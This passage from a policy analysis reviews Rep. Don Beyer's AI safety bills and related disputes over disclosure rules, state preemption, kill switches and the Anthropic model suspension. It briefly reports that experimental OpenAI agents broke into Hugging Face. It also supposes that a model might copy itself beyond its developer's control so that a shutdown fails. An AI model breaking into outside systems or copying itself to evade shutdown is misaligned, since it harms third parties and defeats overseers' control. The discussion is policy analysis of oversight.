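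The bill probably doesn't cover models that a developer uses only inside its own lab. It applies to companies that "provide use of or services from" a foundation model, and its disclosure duties concern the models they provide. The FTC could require some disclosures before a commercial launch, but that wouldn't help with an experimental model that never goes on sale. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were experimental and OpenAI was still testing them, so the bill might not have required any disclosure about them.

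The bill does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model, and it would not give the FTC power to halt a model because it is dangerous. The agency could penalize a developer for hiding bad test results, but a developer that published them honestly and released the model anyway would have complied.

### Arguments over the light design

Beyer wants the bill to regulate lightly. He told Bloomberg Government that the sponsors were trying to avoid both Europe's "heavy-touch" AI Act and the "Wild West". He said he had consulted the AI companies and tried to "minimize objections", and that he didn't want them to give away their "secret sauce". The bill's title refers to "algorithms", but its list of disclosures doesn't include any, and its items on training data call for a summary and a "broad description". This approach is practical because disclosure rules cost less to follow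 than a licensing system, don't require regulators to decide in advance which models are safe, and have a better chance of attracting Republicans.

Some critics still think the bill goes too far. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a center-right think tank, said it seemed designed to "create further avenues for litigation against the technology itself". The bill gives private citizens no new right to sue, but a summary of training data could help someone bring a copyright case, and the 2023 version openly aimed to do so. This objection is to the training-data disclosures, which Congress could weaken while keeping the safety tests. Neil Chilson, a former FTC chief technologist now at the Abundance Institute, which is friendly to the tech industry, said companies might be wary of letting the FTC write the rules while it faces accusations of politicization.

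Companies have also asked for one federal standard instead of many state ones. But this bill has no preemption clause, so California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, would stay in force. SB 53 addresses the worst risks more directly than this bill does. Alston & Bird explains that it requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

Safety groups, by contrast, complain that transparency isn't enough. In September 2026 ARI (2026) and other groups, including Public Citizen and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, wrote to Senate leaders that transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. They asked for mandatory, independent audits, which Beyer's bill lacks. The letter was about a federal framework in general, and ARI had endorsed this bill in March, so ARI presumably sees it as a useful first step.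 That seems right, since the disclosures would give auditors and legislators useful information, but a company could still take a large risk if it was willing to do so publicly.

### Progress in Congress

Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania became the bill's second Republican cosponsor a week after its introduction, and Bloomberg Government described it as "already gaining steam". But the House had referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee, on which Beyer doesn't sit, the day he introduced it, and at the end of August 2026 that was still the last action in LegiScan's record of the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026). The bill is now very unlikely to pass before this Congress ends in January.

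On 24 September, Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford proposed their own bipartisan AI transparency bill, which would also have the FTC enforce disclosure rules for certain AI companies, as Gold reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (2026).

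## Other AI safety bills and disputes with the administration

Beyer has backed several other AI safety bills since 2023, mostly as a cosponsor. The earlier bills each address a narrow problem, such as nuclear launches or the government's own use of AI. The SAFE AI Act, which he and two colleagues outlined in November 2026, would go much further by regulating frontier developers directly. Over the past year, he has also argued with the Trump administration about whether states may regulate AI and how the federal government should check powerful models.

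### Nuclear launches, federal agencies and AI flaws

In April 2023 Beyer, Ted Lieu, the Colorado Republican Ken Buck and Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, according to Government Executive's *Lawmakers Introduce Bill to Keep AI from Going Nuclear* (2023). The bill would have barred the government from spending money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked "meaningful human control". Markey's office presented it as protection against "any future change in policy", so the aim was to turn existing practice into law.

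Of the earlier bills, this one deals with the largest hazard. In 2026 ARLnow wrote that Beyer had warned of "Skynet"-style risks, after the military AI that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films, though it didn't reproduce the warning. The bill would have ruled out the simplest version of this scenario, in which a machine launches the missiles itself. It would have done less about an AI system that raises a false alarm and leaves a president minutes to decide, because a human would still formally be in control. The bill attracted 25 cosponsors, five of them Republicans. However, AIP's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), an entry in the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, lists no action after the bill's introduction.

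The Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act, which Lieu sponsors, would make federal agencies follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework when they use AI. NIST published the framework in 2023 as voluntary advice. Broadly, an organisation following it decides who is responsible for AI risks, works out where a system could do harm, tests for that harm and acts on the results. The 2024 version of the bill also covered companies that sell AI to the government, according to *Reps Lieu, Nunn, Beyer and Molinaro Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2024). Beyer hoped it would "encourage other organizations and companies to adopt similar standards".

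The bill would probably do more to prevent ordinary failures, such as an agency buying an untested system to screen benefit claims, than catastrophic ones. The framework describes a process but sets no limit on how dangerous a system may be. The 2024 House task force wrote in its report that the framework "only sets the theoretical baseline", according to FedScoop's *Federal agencies would use NIST's AI guidelines under bipartisan House bill*. The 2026 version also exempts national security systems, where a failure could do some of the worst damage.

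Beyer's third project is a national record of AI failures. NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, a catalogue of software weaknesses that organisations worldwide use to find out what to fix. In September 2024 Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act with Obernolte and Beyer. The bill would have required NIST to update the database for AI and study the need for voluntary incident reports, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 9720* (2024). The House Science Committee approved it within five days, but AIP's *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) shows no later action, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended. Lieu and Obernolte revived it in April 2026 in a package of more than 20 bipartisan bills, according to the Office of Rep. Deborah Ross' *Ross Bill Included in Bipartisan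 Proposal to Advance American Leadership in AI*.

In June 2026, Ross, Beyer and the Colorado Republican Jeff Hurd introduced a stronger successor, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act. It would require NIST to build a reporting system rather than study whether one is necessary. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes common definitions, technical standards and a national database of AI vulnerabilities and failures. Writing the definitions would take work because a conventional software bug usually sits in particular lines of code that someone can rewrite, while a trick for getting past a model's safeguards may work only some of the time, on several companies' models, and have no clean fix.

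Reporting would be voluntary, however. This suits a company that wants others to know about a flaw it has found, but it also lets companies stay silent about anything embarrassing. The sponsors introduced the bill a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Under the bill, OpenAI could have reported the breach but would not have had to.

The CREATE AI Act is only loosely an AI safety bill. AIP's *Don Beyer* lists the 2025 version among the bills Beyer sponsored, but his own office, which is the better authority, calls him a lead cosponsor. The bill's shared computing and data could help academics study AI without depending on the companies that build it. That might help safety research, but the bill places no requirements on developers.

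| Bill | Introduced | Beyer's role | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act (H.R. 2894) | April 2023 | Cosponsor | Lapsed without a committee vote |
| Federal AI Risk Management Act (H.R. 6936, then H.R. 8819) | January 2024 and May 2026 | Cosponsor | First version lapsed; second pending |
| AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (H.R. 9720) | September 2024 | Cosponsor | Lapsed after committee approval |
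| CREATE AI Act (H.R. 2385 in 2025) | 2023 and 2025 | Lead cosponsor | First version lapsed; second pending |
| AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (H.R. 9333) | June 2026 | Cosponsor | Pending |

### The SAFE AI Act

On 19 November 2026 Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill would require frontier developers to adopt written safety frameworks and report incidents. In Beyer's release, Jacobs said it would include civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy said it would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work.

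Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described a fuller discussion draft in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The draft would let a regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models and would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

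These powers cover much of what the transparency bill leaves out. Evaluators inside a lab could, in principle, see an experimental model before it went on sale. Liability would give a company a financial reason to contain its agents, since a victim like Hugging Face could seek compensation. The limits on growth are the most relevant to existential risk. If recursive self-improvement let capabilities outpace safety work within months, a rule that applies only when a company launches a product might apply too late.

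Such powers are easy to misuse. An official could block a model to punish a company that has annoyed the president, or to protect a favoured competitor. The sponsors promise "due process", but how well that works will depend on details such as who can appeal, how quickly, and what evidence the government has to show. The delay before the measures start is also a problem. Transformer reported that most would take 18 months to start, so a bill that became law in June 2027 would mostly take effect in December 2028.

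The bill is effectively a proposal for the next Congress. Maloy is its only Republican backer so far, and Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking expert advice on the text and consulting the relevant committees.

### Other House proposals in 2026

The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Obernolte introduced in July, also applies to the most powerful systems. Trahan's office said it would require their developers to disclose risks, submit to independent safety reviews and report dangerous incidents to the government. Trahan has since revised the bill. According to Transformer, the new version shares some of the SAFE AI Act's main features, including a Commerce Department regulator that can block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. Beyer and Trahan led the September letter to House leaders, but it endorsed no particular bill, and her office's account of the FRONTIER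 Act does not name him as a cosponsor.

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut down each one. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The release names only Lieu and Moran as the bill's authors and doesn't list Beyer among its supporters.

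A kill switch is useful only if someone notices the problem in time. In the Hugging Face breach, nobody would have known at first which system to shut down. The bill would also require companies to report incidents and preserve forensic records, which might help investigators find the source sooner. A shutdown might still fail if a model had already copied itself to computers its developer didn't control.

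Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas went much further in September. Their bill would ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). It would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions. The test for deception could cover models already in use if read literally.

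Roll Call's report doesn't mention Beyer, and he didn't call for a ban or a general pause in the statements he and his office published that autumn. This doesn't prove that he opposes one, since members often focus on their own bill and stay silent about a colleague's. But the SAFE AI outline suggests that he prefers to let development continue under a regulator that can step in.

### The fight over state laws

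Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, after Congress had twice declined to override them, according to The Spokesman-Review. An executive order can't repeal a state law. This one instead directed the attorney general to lead a task force that would challenge state laws in court, and states that kept such laws could lose federal broadband money, MeriTalk reported. Thirty-eight states had adopted more than 100 AI laws in 2025, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited by MeriTalk.

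The administration argued that a patchwork of state rules would hold back innovation and hurt start-ups. This argument has some merit. A developer usually sells the same model in every state, so one strict state can set the rule for the whole country, even though no one outside that state voted for it. Google can afford lawyers to track 50 legislatures, but a company with 20 employees probably can't. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would leave some state laws in place, such as those protecting children.

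Beyer's main reply, at the Punchbowl News conference, was that until Congress had built a real framework, it was "irresponsible not to let the states try" (MeriTalk). He also argued there that Congress can learn from what the states do. That argument is strongest for frequent, visible harms. If ten states regulate AI hiring tools in ten different ways, researchers can compare the results. They can't compare rates of AI-assisted pandemics that way, and waiting for the data would be dangerous. States could still show Congress which reporting rules companies manage to follow and which produce useless paperwork.

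He also predicted that blocking state laws would make Congress less likely to act, and called this the order's "unstated goal" in the statement that ALXnow published. His prediction is plausible because companies that face many state laws have good reason to ask Congress for a single federal one. Events in 2026 are weak evidence of whether he was right, because the Hugging Face breach and the warnings from AI researchers gave Congress other reasons to act.

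Beyer also said the order "likely violates" the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution doesn't give the federal government. This is an argument against preempting state laws by executive order, but it would not rule out preemption in general, since Congress can often override state laws when it regulates interstate commerce.

His bill against the order, the GUARDRAILS Act, has one operative sentence. The order would have "no force or effect", and no federal money could be spent on carrying it out, according to U.S. House of Representatives' *The GUARDRAILS Act* (2025). The draft is dated 12 December, the day after Trump signed the order, but Beyer did not introduce the bill until 20 March 2026. In December he said he was exploring options with members of both parties, but all 33 cosponsors listed in the official record, U.S. House of Representatives'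 *Guaranteeing and Upholding Americans' Right to Decide Responsible AI Laws and Standards* (2026), are Democrats. Trump would almost certainly veto the bill, so it is mainly a statement of opposition. It wouldn't stop Congress from preempting state laws itself.

Obernolte and Trahan proposed this in June, in a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would block state limits on AI development for three years, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) named four other members as backers, but not Beyer. This fits his offer at the Punchbowl conference to join a Republican framework if it left out "something like the present preemption".

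The draft posed a harder choice than the December order because it offered federal safety rules in exchange for overriding state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because it would override so many state laws. Someone mainly worried about extinction might accept that trade if the federal rules were strong and the state laws they replaced were mostly about other issues.

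In his office's March press release for the GUARDRAILS Act, *Beyer, Matsui, Lieu, Jacobs, McClain Delaney Introduce Legislation to Repeal White House*, Beyer said states must keep their powers "until federal action ensures" that AI is safe, which leaves room for preemption later. The SAFE AI outline goes further, since Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Developers could then face stricter state rules even after Congress had acted, and the companies' complaint about a patchwork of state rules would remain.

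### Voluntary reviews and the Anthropic suspension

Trump signed another AI order on 2 June 2026. It let frontier developers voluntarily submit new models to federal cybersecurity agencies for review, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Beyer replied in a statement from his office that companies could still release powerful models "without undergoing meaningful evaluation or review". He also objected that much of the process would be classified and that the order set out no procedure for dealing with threats that a review found.

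The last point is a good one, because someone needs the authority to act if a test shows that a model can break into power stations. Beyer's own transparency bill doesn't provide that authority either, though it would at least make test results public, unlike a classified review.

On 12 June the Commerce Department acted without any such procedure, ordering Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching them off for everyone. The order followed a report of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and that other companies' public models could do similar things, according to ARLnow's *Beyer calls Trump administration's approach to AI 'haphazard' after advanced models pulled*.

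ARLnow asked Beyer whether the suspension was justified and proportionate. He didn't answer directly, but called the administration's general approach "haphazard" and said that "last-minute export controls" were not a sustainable way to govern AI. He argued that the standards he wanted from Congress would give developers and regulators a "consistent and predictable framework".

Beyer first complained that the government was reviewing too little, and then about how it intervened. The complaints are compatible because he wanted mandatory rules that companies knew in advance. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, noted that the June order had expressly disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing", but argued that the administration's actions since April amounted to a licensing system anyway. A company in that position has the burdens of a licence without knowing how to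 get one.

Still, officials can't rely on general standards when a model looks dangerous and Congress hasn't passed any. Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress in July that the restrictions, by then described as temporary, rested on national security concerns. He called them a step towards objective standards for reviewing frontier models across the government, according to Swift (2026), in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*. If the danger was real, acting quickly with an awkward legal tool may have been better than waiting. The government hasn't published enough about its concern for outsiders to judge, and Beyer didn't say in his statement what he would have done that week.

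In September he asked the Federal Aviation Administration to suspend an AI system for managing flights at Washington-area airports until controllers' feedback and "independently verified stress testing" had shown it was safe. *Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA* (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, 2026) says he had learned that the FAA adopted the system without consulting controllers on its design or training them to use it.

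On 29 September, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters later reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Beyer doesn't mention the accord in either of his AI safety announcements of 19 November. Jacobs came closer to addressing it in the SAFE AI release, where she said Americans' safety should never depend on "a company's promise".
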